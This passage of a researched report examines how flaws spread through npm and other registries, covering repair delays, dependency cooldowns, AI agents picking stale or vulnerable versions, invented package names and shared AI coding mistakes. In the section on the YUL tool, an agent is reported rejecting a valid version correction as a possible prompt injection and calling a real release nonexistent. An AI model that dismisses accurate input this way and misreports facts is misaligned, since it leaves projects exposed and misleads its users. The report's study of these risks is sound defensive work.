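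Nearly all the timed incidents ended within a few hours, when somebody withdrew or replaced the release. They show fairly well how fast a bad release of a popular npm package spreads in its first hours, but almost nothing about the following days, when a mistake that nobody had noticed would spread the most.

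## How long does it take to notice a flaw and deliver the repair?

The malicious axios releases were available for only about three hours because somebody noticed them almost at once. An accidental flaw usually lasts far longer, because finding it, fixing it and getting users to install the fix can each take months or years.

### Until someone notices

*Original Sin of npm* measured how long about 1,500 known vulnerabilities in npm packages took to appear in a public database after the first vulnerable version was released. The median was 71 months, almost six years. Serious flaws didn't appear any sooner, and critical ones took about four months longer.

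The time to notice is probably somewhat shorter than that, because people often find a flaw well before it is made public. *Original Sin of npm* cites Decan and colleagues (2018), who studied six years of npm security reports covering 399 vulnerabilities in 269 packages. In their data, vulnerabilities were published about a year after discovery on average. The starting date may also be too early, since advisories often list every version before the repair as vulnerable, and usually nobody has checked whether the oldest ones contain the faulty code. On the other hand, the data omit flaws that nobody has found yet.

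The known AI-written vulnerabilities can't show whether AI mistakes are found faster than human ones. Coding agents that sign their work came into wide use only around 2025, so the Vibe Security Radar's list contains only vulnerabilities that somebody found fairly quickly and omits any that are still undiscovered.

Malicious releases are usually discovered much sooner than accidental flaws. Heffner's *patch fast let it bake* cites the security company StepSecurity as saying that most are found within 24 hours. Malware normally has to do something unusual, such as running a script at installation or contacting an unfamiliar server, and scanners check new releases for such behavior. They are less likely to catch an unsafe file path written by a coding assistant, because it looks like ordinary code.

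*CHASE* (2026) describes an exception, a PyPI package that stole login details for Amazon's cloud service and stayed up from March 2021 to November 2024. It had 37,100 downloads, or about 840 a month, and scanners probably made some of those. A package with so few users has few people who might notice something wrong.

### Until a repaired version is published

Maintainers usually publish a repair before anyone announces the flaw. In *Original Sin of npm*, this was true of 83.1% of vulnerabilities. Another 9.7% got a repair afterward, and 7.1% still had none. The median repair came out 19 days before the announcement and 59 months after the first vulnerable release.

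Javan Jafari, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Dependency Practices for Vulnerability Mitigation*, found that repairs for npm vulnerabilities came an average of 1.17 days after public disclosure, and that only four of 458 took more than a day. This average doesn't include the weeks or months before disclosure, when people who find flaws normally tell the maintainers in private and give them time to prepare.

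Ul Haq and colleagues measured how long vulnerabilities lasted in Java packages on Maven Central, from the first release with the flaw to the first later release without it. They report an average of about 1,700 days, more than four and a half years, but also that most repairs came within about 150 days. Both can be true only if the remaining repairs took far longer. If half of all repairs took 150 days, the other half must have averaged 3,250 days, or about nine years. Much of that time probably passed before anyone knew about the flaw.

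A finished repair can also remain unreleased. In *Lags in the Release, Adoption, and Propagation of npm Vulnerability Fixes* (2021), Chinthanet, Kula and colleagues describe a repair to socket.io, a package for network communication. Its developers merged the repair on April 27, 2012, but didn't release it until July 25, 89 days later.

Repairs often wait for other changes that go out in the same release. Chinthanet and colleagues examined 231 repairing releases by hand and found that in 92% of them, at most one in seven commits was related to the repair. The median repair was 10 lines long, in a release that changed 219 lines.

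Some projects maintain several release series at once, and a repair may reach the main codebase but never the older series that people still install. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses Nisimi's search for such gaps. These gaps used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find, which presumably helps attackers as much as defenders.

### Until dependents install the repair

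Chinthanet and colleagues collected 1,290 repairing releases and followed them through a network of 1.55 million npm releases. They found that publishing a repair quickly did not make dependents adopt it quickly. One reason is that many dependents were using an old series of the package. Among 2,937 direct dependents of packages that had published their repair as a bug-fix release, the moves to a safe version looked like this:

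| What the dependent did | Share |
|---|---|
| took a bug-fix update | 21.3% |
| took a minor update | 36.8% |
| took a major update | 22.4% |
| stopped using the package | 19.5% |

Suppose a package's maintainers publish a repair as version 1.4.4. A project that uses 1.4.3 gets a few changed lines. A project still on 1.2.0 also gets everything that changed in 1.3 and 1.4, so its programmer may have to test or rewrite her own code before installing the update. She may also not know that the repair is urgent. In ten cases that researchers picked at random, the developers' discussions of the repair never explicitly mentioned a vulnerability.

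For repairs in the newest series, the median delay at the first step, from the package to its direct dependents, was 164 days. The second step added a median of 157 days and the third 130. For repairs in older series, the first-step median was 89 days. Medians don't add up exactly, but a dependent three steps away from a repair in the newest series could easily wait more than a year.

Chinthanet and colleagues overestimated the delay for projects that install afresh, because they treated a dependent as vulnerable if the lowest version it accepted was vulnerable. A project that asks for ^1.4.3 would count as vulnerable until somebody edited its manifest, even though a fresh install would already bring in 1.4.4. This is why their delays seem to contradict the finding by Pinckney and colleagues that 90% of updates reach a fresh install with no action by anyone downstream.

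Javan Jafari and colleagues instead worked out which version each dependent would install. Of 201,027 npm packages that had installed a vulnerable dependency, about 64% could get the repair within a day. About 37%, or 74,909 packages, still hadn't adopted it when the data ended in January 2020. These shares add up to slightly more than 100%, so at least one must be slightly off, but almost no packages fell between the two groups, and only 546 took between two days and two weeks.

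Few of these packages had a delay close to the average of 192.5 days. If the delay was roughly zero days in the fast group, it must have averaged about 530 days in the slow group, where most packages still lacked the repair.

Version constraints explain much of this split. With flexible constraints, a repair arrives as quickly as the flaw did, but with a pinned dependency, the result depends on when it was pinned. If the maintainer of the invented layout package pins escape 1.4.2 and then abandons the project, the dental clinic's reminder service never receives the flaw in 1.4.3. If he pins 1.4.3 instead, every new install includes the flaw, possibly for years, even though the repaired version, 1.4.4, is available in the registry. A lockfile can preserve a flaw in the same way if someone updates it between the bad release and the repair.

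Narrow version constraints can also exclude repairs. In Pinckney and colleagues' data, almost all security repairs were bug-fix releases, but Javan Jafari and colleagues found that more than 30% were minor or major releases. A project that accepts only bug-fix releases would miss those repairs until somebody edited its manifest.

A study published in 2023 checked the latest versions of 356,283 active npm packages and found that 20.0% could still bring in a vulnerability whose repair had been available for over a year. *Original Sin of npm* used more recent data, starting from a 2023 list of packages, and found that 21.6% had at least one known vulnerability among their dependencies. That figure includes flaws with recent repairs or none, so the two shares aren't directly comparable. Just 23 vulnerabilities accounted for half of all the cases in the newer study, so a few updates in the right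 packages could clear up many of them.

### Waiting before installing

A project can avoid most malicious releases by waiting a few days before installing new versions. In November 2025, the programmer William Woodruff argued that every project should have such a cooldown. Willison (2025) summarizes the reasoning: people often find an attack within a few hours, so projects that install updates on the day of release are most at risk.

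Woodruff looked at ten attacks. In eight of them the bad release was available for less than a week, so a seven-day cooldown would have kept it out. A 14-day cooldown would have stopped nine. He calls this a very small sample, as quoted in *on dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025).

The makers of install programs responded quickly. Willison (2026) lists five programs, including pip for Python and npm's own, that added or improved a cooldown setting between October 2025 and February 2026. Projects were slower to adopt cooldowns. Tanaka and colleagues found that by the end of April 2026, only 135 of 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot had set one, most often of seven days. Many did so because a checking tool warned them that the setting was missing. The researchers point out that nobody has shown either seven days or GitHub's later three-day default to be the best period.

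Cooldowns also delay repairs. A seven-day cooldown matters little to a project that normally takes months to update, but it accounts for almost all of the delay in a project that merges updates within hours. Dependabot exempts security updates, and a few projects exempt packages that handle encryption. But a bot can identify a security update only once there is an advisory, and the median repair on npm comes out 19 days before its advisory. Until the advisory is published, the cooldown applies to the repair as it would to any other update.

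A seven-day wait would still usually end before the announcement, but an attacker could read the repair and work out the flaw first. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) covers an article in which the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can now turn such public clues into working attacks. If he is right, each day of waiting for a repair has become riskier.

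Other critics doubt that cooldowns would work if everyone used them. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that cooldowns rely on people without one to serve as "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers". Paterson would rather have the registry hold new uploads in a queue. insanitybit points out that Woodruff's count comes from a time when few projects waited, and that attacks might take longer to discover if most projects did.

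Supporters can reply that scanners are able to check code before users run it, and scanners did catch the axios malware and the debug and chalk releases. But scanners aren't always first to find an attack. The tj-actions attack was discovered only once the code was running in somebody's builds, and a developer found the Shai-Hulud worm.

The reply is much weaker for accidental errors, which most AI coding errors are. People noticed the faulty is-promise release because their builds failed. If every project had waited seven days, the builds would have failed a week later. But as long as some people install early, a cooldown protects the rest from this kind of error, and a repaired version may be available by the end of the wait.

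A one-week cooldown does almost nothing against a quiet vulnerability. A week is so short compared with the median of 71 months that nearly all such flaws would pass through unnoticed, and the cooldown would then delay their repairs by a week.

### What AI changed in 2026

AI models have made it much faster to find flaws that used to stay hidden for years. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which let companies search their own software with its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also searched open-source code. By November 2, it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of repairs for 629 of the vulnerabilities, or about 12% (Anthropic, 2026).

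Some of the other reports were probably too recent for a repair, and maintainers may have repaired some flaws without telling Anthropic. Still, there is little sign that they are catching up. As of May, they had repaired 75 of the 530 high-severity and critical flaws reported, or 14%. This compares only roughly with the November figure, which covers flaws of every severity.

The security expert Bruce Schneier was skeptical of the early figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he found it odd that almost none of the flaws had a patch and criticized Anthropic for withholding the details. He also rejected the idea that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. Anthropic now publishes details of individual flaws on its dashboard after their disclosure period ends.

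According to Anthropic, the bottleneck is people's capacity to check reports and to write and distribute patches. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, describes the same problem as a maintainer. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) recalls that earlier AI reports described functions and crashes that didn't exist. The curl project stopped paying rewards for reports in February 2026.

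The newer reports of flaws are mostly accurate, but there are a great many of them, and each takes hours or days to assess. The better ones take longer. Some describe a real bug that isn't a vulnerability, and several people may report the same flaw because they use the same tools. Once someone has confirmed the problem, repairing it is usually quick, though the reports rarely include a fix.

Anthropic's reports average about 7.5 per project. If each took one working day to assess, a maintainer would need a week and a half for these alone. Many maintainers are volunteers. Quintin (2026), in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, notes that even PHP, the programming language used by nearly 70% of websites, depends on a small number of people working in their free time.

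Organizations with paid staff have coped better. Resilient Cyber's *the receipts are in* reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Palo Alto Networks released over five times as many patches as usual.

AI can both find flaws and write repairs, but the results still need checking. Half of the AI-generated vulnerability patches in a study co-written by the security researcher Keith Hoodlet didn't work, according to his interview with Josh Bressers, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (2026). A failed patch can be worse than a late one, because developers who depend on the software install it and believe they are safe. AI coding tools are also adding to the backlog of security problems and component updates, according to OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in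 Software Maintenance* (2026), which draws on a Linux Foundation report.

The figure of 629 also covers only the repairs maintainers have made, and users still have to install them. Finding flaws faster doesn't help a project that pins an old version. If these repairs spread like the npm repairs that Javan Jafari and colleagues timed, nearly two thirds of the affected packages could get them within a day, but most of the others would still have the flaw a year later.

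## How do AI tools change which packages and versions projects use?

A project can receive a fix to a package only if its manifest, the file that lists its dependencies, allows the fixed version. Coding agents now write part of many manifests. An agent that specifies an old version can exclude a fix from the start, and if it gives the wrong package name, the project may depend on code that nobody meant to use.

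### Versions with known vulnerabilities

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* examined 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests by agents and people. For each package that a pull request added or updated, the researchers looked up which vulnerabilities were public at the time. Agents chose a vulnerable version in 924 of 37,574 cases (2.46%), and people did so in 659 of 40,110 (1.64%). At the human rate, agents would have chosen a vulnerable version about 300 fewer times.

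When agents chose a vulnerable version, a safe one already existed in 86.58% of cases, similar to the 83.31% for people. But people's mistakes were easier to fix. Only 12.9% of the vulnerable versions they chose needed a major upgrade to reach a safe release, compared with 36.8% of those that agents chose. The usual npm constraints don't accept major releases, so projects that need one would stay vulnerable until somebody edited the manifest, and perhaps the code too. An agent may not be able to do this alone. In *Update from Hell* (2026), leading coding agents had an hour to upgrade a dependency and fix whatever broke, and even the strongest had difficulty.

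Agents' changes fixed 826 vulnerabilities and introduced 924, while people's fixed 1,975 and introduced 659. The researchers didn't know whether the two groups had similar tasks, and their counts suggest that the tasks differed. The 6,618 human pull requests contained an average of nearly ten dependency changes, compared with about 1.6 in the 33,596 agent ones. Some of the human pull requests were probably large updates of old packages, which would remove many vulnerabilities at once. The difference between 2.46% and 1.64% is less affected by this problem because those percentages cover only the versions chosen, but an agent working on an older project may still have had fewer safe versions to choose from.

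### Recalling a version and looking it up

Sharma and colleagues tested agents under more controlled conditions. They wrote 60 short tasks, ten for each of six package systems, based on the most downloaded packages in each. Each task asked for a feature without naming a package. One asked for a Python project that does heavy calculations with arrays and matrices. Two agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, tried each task three times. The table leaves out runs in which the agent didn't declare the expected package, usually because it wrote the feature itself.

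| Package system | Stale runs, Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions (build steps) | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| all | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

GitHub Actions accounts for most of the stale runs. Without it, the rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. GitHub Actions has no install command that finds the newest version, so both agents wrote version numbers from memory. For example, they asked for version 4 of a common build step called checkout when the latest release was 7.0.1.

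On npm and PyPI, agents usually ran an install command without giving a version. The install program looked up the newest release in the registry and wrote its version number into the manifest. Maven fell in between. Opus checked the Maven registry before writing the manifest in 24 of 30 runs, but DeepSeek did so in only 14, which probably explains much of the difference in their results.

Looking up a version works better than recalling it because a model's training data doesn't include releases that came out after a certain date. The registry is normally current, but a lookup can still go wrong. DeepSeek twice used a search service whose index was out of date, and once it found the newest release of a database package but chose a much older one "for predictability". Some old versions were the right choice, however. One task involved a project for an old version of Java, which recent Kotlin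 releases no longer support.

The npm result of zero stale versions is uncertain because it comes from only nine runs. If the true rate of stale versions were 20%, nine independent runs would still avoid them all about 13% of the time. The Python result is better evidence because it is based on 44 runs.

YUL, the tool that Sharma and colleagues built, checks each dependency as an agent writes it. If the version is stale, the tool blocks the change and supplies the latest version number. With YUL switched on, agents that first wrote a stale version ended up with the latest release in 39 of 42 Opus runs and 52 of 54 DeepSeek runs. DeepSeek sometimes treated the correction as suspect because the suggested version was newer than anything in its training data. In 11 runs it flagged a possible prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants to mislead an AI tool. In one of those runs it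 described version 7 of a build step as nonexistent.

### What an old version keeps out

In the earlier example, version 1.4.2 of the invented package escape was sound, 1.4.3 contained a flaw and 1.4.4 repaired it. Suppose that an agent adds escape to a new project a month after the repair. The result depends on what it writes in the manifest:

| The agent writes | Version installed | If 1.4.5 brings a new flaw |
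|---|---|---|
| exactly 1.4.2, from memory | 1.4.2 (sound) | the flaw stays out |
| exactly 1.4.3, from memory | 1.4.3 (flawed) | the new flaw stays out, and so does the old flaw's repair |
| ^1.4.2, from memory | 1.4.4 (repaired) | the next fresh install brings it in |
| ^1.4.4, after a lookup | 1.4.4 (repaired) | the next fresh install brings it in |

When an agent pins a package to an exact version from memory, the project misses later fixes as well as bad releases, as with any pinned dependency. The third row shows that recalling an old version number does little harm if the agent writes it as a range.

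The second row shows how a flaw can keep spreading after it has been repaired. Once a repair is out, new projects normally install the repaired version, so the number of exposed projects should start to fall. But if a model's training data ended between the flawed release and the repair, the model may recommend the flawed version for as long as people use the model, exposing each new project that accepts the recommendation. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. The agents in the pull request data chose about 800 vulnerable versions when a safe one was available, though some of those choices may have had other causes.

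Always taking the newest release can expose a project to malicious code that nobody has caught yet. During the three hours when the malicious axios 1.14.1 was on npm, a tool that required the latest version would have directed agents to it. An agent could avoid most of this risk by looking up the newest version that is at least a few days old, which is a form of cooldown.

Pinning a GitHub Action to an old version tag doesn't keep out bad releases, because someone can move the tag to different code, as the tj-actions attacker did. YUL suggests pinning these steps to the hash of a specific commit, which nobody can point to different code.

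### Which packages the tools choose

Several packages can often do the same job, and the one an agent picks gains another project that depends on it. If AI tools always picked the same few packages, a flaw in any of them would reach more projects.

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, all now old, on 525 Python tasks that didn't name a package. Each model used only 32 to 39 different packages across all the tasks. The three most common for every model were NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib, which handle numerical arrays, data tables and charts. The models used NumPy in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it.

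The small number of packages isn't strong evidence that the models default to a few packages, because the reference solutions used only 34 between them and the prompts told the models to use an outside package. A test with new projects gives stronger evidence. The researchers asked each of the eight models 100 times to write the first code for a database project, and every model used a package called SQLAlchemy in at least 99% of its answers.

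Models also tend to recommend established packages. Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, gave six models 112 Python questions from Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers. The third-party packages in the answers had a median age of nearly eight years and a median of 1,140 dependents. AI recommendations could therefore spread an AI-made flaw in a popular package to more projects. A flaw in a new package probably wouldn't spread this way, at least until later models had seen the package in their training data.

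Agents working in real projects use far more packages. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) found 3,988 different outside packages in the code that agents added in 26,760 pull requests. Much of this variety must come from the projects themselves, because an agent adding code to a project already built on React, a package for building web pages, isn't really choosing React.

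The packages that agents added to manifests are a better guide to the agents' preferences. Twist and Zhang counted 2,128 additions of 1,119 different packages. The most common Python addition, `requests`, appeared in only 24 of the 200 Python pull requests that added any package. Much of the variety came from a few pull requests that set up whole new projects, but there is little sign here that agents keep choosing the same few packages.

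It is much less clear how often agents add packages. Twist and Zhang found new dependencies in only 1.3% of pull requests. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* drew on the same collection of pull requests, but its figures imply about 24,000 additions by agents, eleven times as many as Twist and Zhang found. It covered more languages and somewhat more pull requests, but that is unlikely to explain the gap. Twist and Zhang may have missed many additions, because they found that only nine of 7,480 JavaScript and TypeScript pull requests added a package, and programmers in those languages use a great many packages.

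### Packages that don't exist

A model can also recommend a package it has made up. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often this happened with 16 models, the best of which were versions of GPT-4. Half of their prompts came from Stack Overflow questions, and a model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript, took package names from the install commands in them, and asked each model which packages its code needed. They checked the names against complete lists of the packages on PyPI and npm.

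Of the 2.23 million package names the models generated, 19.7% were for packages that didn't exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for openly available ones. The nonexistent packages had 205,474 different names.

Registering an invented package name helps an attacker only if the model repeats the name. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came up all ten times, and in 39% it never came up again. An attacker could therefore find the names that recur by asking the same question several times. Most names would work for only one model, though, because 81% of them were never produced by a second model.

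Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist, about the same as for the best models two years earlier. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name. The comparison with 2024 is rough because Churilov took names from the code itself instead of asking the models to list packages. Both studies tested models without tools, so agents that can check a registry may have much lower rates.

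Some package names that seem invented come from confusing two correct names. A Python package can have one name for installation and another for use in code. Programmers install scikit-learn, for example, but load it as sklearn. Churilov counted such names as errors in earlier versions of the paper, and correcting this and some smaller problems lowered every model's error rate by about a fifth.

An invented package name does little damage while nobody owns it, because the install fails and the programmer or agent sees an error. The danger begins when somebody registers the name. Churilov found 2,282 invented names, and when he checked them again in November, about six months later, people had registered 25 of them (1.1%). At least one of the 25 had contained malware. The number of attacks is unknown, because researchers also register such names to protect people and Churilov didn't inspect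 most of the new packages.

Churilov had also accidentally published an earlier, longer list of names that all five models seemed to have invented. After the corrections, 104 of those names still counted as inventions. Attackers don't seem to have used the list, since only one of the 104 was registered, and that package was empty. But the comparison was so small that it could only have detected a large effect.

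The security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models often told people to install a Python package called huggingface-cli, which didn't exist. He published a harmless package under that name in January 2024, and Willison (2024) reports in *1st April 2024* that it had 30,000 downloads in three months. Scanners and copying services account for some of any package's downloads, but usually only in the first day or so. Durnas reports in *What is Slopsquatting?* that Alibaba had copied the faulty install command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

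Durnas also describes a malicious npm package called unused-imports, whose name is a shortened form of a real package's name. It still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. Its owner may have been counting on AI mistakes, but Durnas says this can't be proved.

Giving a model access to package information reduces how often it invents packages but doesn't eliminate the problem. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested retrieval, in which a program searches for relevant information and adds it to the model's prompt. Retrieval cut the average share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5% across eight models, some of them very small. Sharma and colleagues point out that it helped in only 18 of the study's 32 combinations of model and language.

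Even checking that a package exists doesn't ensure that it's the right one. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that researchers had listed as typical AI inventions, and all four were on PyPI. One was tabula, which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. The right package for that is tabula-py; tabula formats plain-text tables and was last released in 2012. An agent that checked only whether the name existed would install tabula by mistake.

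### How react-codeshift spread

The best-documented case of an AI error spreading between projects involves an invented package name on npm. The name spread through agent skills, which are folders of instructions, often with scripts, that tell a coding agent how to do a particular kind of task. Developers share skills mostly by copying them.

In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced the name react-codeshift to a commit of October 17, 2025, in a GitHub repository called wshobson/agents. The commit added 47 AI-written skills, apparently without human review. At least two of them contained instructions to run react-codeshift, a package that had never existed, to modernize old React code. The model seems to have merged the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

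When Eriksen searched GitHub in December, the name was in more than 200 repositories. By January 14, 2026, 89 days after the first commit, it was in 237. The average over those 89 days is between two and three new repositories a day, but Eriksen doesn't date the individual copies, so they may have appeared steadily or mostly in the first weeks.

Nearly all the copies were forks, which duplicate a whole repository and take only a few clicks to make on GitHub. About 100 of them kept the file in exactly the same place. One user had copied it into more than 30 of their own repositories, and somebody had translated it into Japanese. None of the repositories was a major project. Somebody who forked a repository for one of the other 46 skills would have received this one too, so the 237 repositories show how far the name had spread, but not how many people were using the skill.

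Eriksen registered react-codeshift on January 14 with a harmless, empty package. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal for any new package because scanners fetch it, and then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 over the next five days. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the skill, since downloads of other unused names drop to zero after the first day. This seems likely, but the counts don't identify who made the requests, and 12 downloads is a very small number. If an attacker had owned the name, perhaps two or three computers a day would have run the malicious code.

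Here the error spread because people copied a file, which is different from the two routes described so far. The copies didn't depend on the original, so they didn't inherit the error through a version constraint, and each project's AI tool hadn't made the mistake independently. There was no version number to update and no manifest where a bot could find the problem.

In *Skill Constellations*, Seddik (2026) used the dated history of skill files on GitHub to reconstruct 2.19 million cases of a repository acquiring a skill in the format's first ten months. Most of the copying happened in bulk, when a repository took in a large part of another's collection, so a few collections were the source of nearly all copies. One skill, a set of guidelines for web design, reached 972 repositories through chains of up to 12 successive copies.

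Skills spread slowly by npm's standards. A new skill reached only a small part of its eventual users in the first week, and most of the spread took several weeks. The axios malware reached its first victim in 89 seconds, but a skill spreads only when somebody decides to copy it.

Corrections spread even less well. Seddik found that only 20.9% of copies followed a later change to the original. The original file containing the invented name react-codeshift seems to have been corrected. A listing on Tessl, a site that catalogues skills, shows the file calling jscodeshift with scripts from react-codemod instead. If its copies behaved like those in Seddik's data, about 187 of the other 236 repositories would still have the invented name. This estimate is rough because Seddik left out forks, which are easier to update than ordinary copies.

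Like skills, llms.txt files can contain bad names. Some websites publish these files to help AI tools read their documentation. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* (2026) reports that researchers found llms.txt files on 120 domains pointing to unclaimed names, and that agents had installed code from names like these inside company networks.

All the react-codeshift commands requested the same package name from npm, so when one person registered it, all 237 repositories were safe from an attacker, whether or not their owners corrected the file. A skill with an instruction for agents to use an unsafe setting would be much harder to deal with, because somebody would have to find and correct each copy.

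## Do different AI models make the same coding mistakes?

The invented name react-codeshift spread because people copied a file. Unrelated projects can also end up with the same flaw without copying, if their coding assistants use AI models that tend to make the same mistakes. People working separately also make some of the same mistakes as each other, so any test of AI models needs a human baseline.

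### Twenty-seven students and one specification

The best-known evidence on whether human programmers make the same mistakes comes from research on N-version programming, a 1978 method for making critical software safer. Several programmers write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently. Two independent programs that each fail on one input in a thousand should both fail on only one input in a million.

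In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program takes up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests.

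Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and checked the results against a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that this would have happened only about 127 times if the programs had failed independently at the same rates.

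About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of the problem were harder than others, and the students largely agreed on which parts were hardest. The researchers didn't blame the specification, which they had already cleaned up after an earlier experiment. Shared teaching doesn't seem to explain the overlap either, because all the shared faults in the early analysis appeared at both universities.

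Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson objected in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had made inaccurate statements about their work. The experiment does have clear limits, since it covered one small program and most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their courses.

### The same task for coding agents

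Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the original specification to coding agents. The researchers used five agent systems with 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and asked each model for one version in Python, one in Rust and one in Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 entry tests. The researchers then ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs.

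| | Students (1986) | Coding agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| number expected if independent | 127 | 115 |
| most programs failing on one input | 8 | 18 (inferred) |

The agents' programs failed less often, but this doesn't show that agents outperform professional programmers. The Shape of Code points out that later experiments with people had much lower error rates than the 1986 one. The specification has also been public for decades, so the models' training data may include discussions of it.

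Failures were shared by many more programs among the agents than among the students, even though the agents' joint failures were 3.7 times the expected number, compared with about ten times for the students. These ratios count an input once whether two programs fail on it or 18 do, so the lower ratio doesn't show that the agents' programs were more independent. Among the students, 71% of the joint failures involved only two or three programs. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three agent programs, and their counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. Sixteen of those 18 failed on no other inputs, although they came from different agent systems and were in different languages.

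The cause was a mistake in geometry. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, the faulty programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than necessary, because a circle with the longest side as its diameter already covers the third point. The programs therefore rejected some sets of points that did fit. A few rarer failures came from ambiguous wording in the specification instead.

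OpenAI's Codex didn't make this mistake, and none of its 11 accepted programs failed on any input. But Ron and colleagues generated only one program for each combination of agent, model and language, so a second attempt by the same agent might have produced a different result.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

A single task can't show whether such overlaps are common. Nogueira and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 programming contest problems. They selected these from 1,651 by removing problems that were too easy, too hard or too short, along with six that had more than one correct output.

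For each problem, every model wrote programs in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust, using three kinds of prompt: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Five attempts at each combination produced 900 programs per problem, or about 200,000 in all. The researchers discarded the 40.8% that failed basic tests. Another 40.2% passed every test. The remaining 19.0% worked in part but failed some tests, and these programs show whether different models make the same mistakes.

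Two programs can fail the same test by chance, and programs that fail many tests will do so often. If one program fails F₁ of T tests, the other fails F₂, and their failures are unrelated, the expected number of shared failures is

**E = F₁ × F₂ / T**

The researchers compared this with O, the number of failures the two programs actually shared:

**Z = (O − E) / √V, where V = F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / (T²(T − 1))**

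V is the variance, or how much the number of shared failures would vary by chance. A Z score near 0 means the programs share about as many failures as chance predicts, and a positive score means they share more.

Suppose two programs run the same 20 tests, and one fails 4 while the other fails 5. If their failures were unrelated, they would share E = 4 × 5 / 20 = 1 failure on average. If they actually share 4, the variance is V = (4 × 5 × 16 × 15) / (400 × 19) = 0.63, and the overlap is Z = (4 − 1) / √0.63, or about 3.8, standard deviations above that average. Programs with unrelated failures would share all 4 in about one in 970 cases.

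Across all pairs of programs, the average Z score on ordinary tests was 2.04. For the average problem, 65.9% of program pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance.

The choice of model affected similarity the most. Pairs from the same model scored 0.36 higher on average than pairs from different models. The least similar combination, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 0.80, while Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, two of the weaker models, averaged 2.40. Changing the programming language reduced similarity slightly. Changing the prompt, even to request an unconventional solution, made almost no difference.

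### How hard tests can mimic shared mistakes

The formula for E treats every test as equally hard, but some tests are harder than others. Suppose both programs pass the 10 easiest of 20 tests, and each fails 5 of the other 10 at random. They would share 2.5 failures on average, but the formula gives only 5 × 5 / 20 = 1.25. The average Z score would be about 1.5, even though their failures on the hard tests were unrelated.

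Nogueira and colleagues dealt with this by scoring two groups of tests separately. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and an average of about 21 edge-case tests, which use extreme inputs such as the largest number the problem allows. The overlap remained on the ordinary tests alone, so edge cases can't be the whole explanation. But the ordinary tests probably varied in difficulty too. The example shows how much that could add to the overlap, so part of the 2.04 may reflect hard tests.

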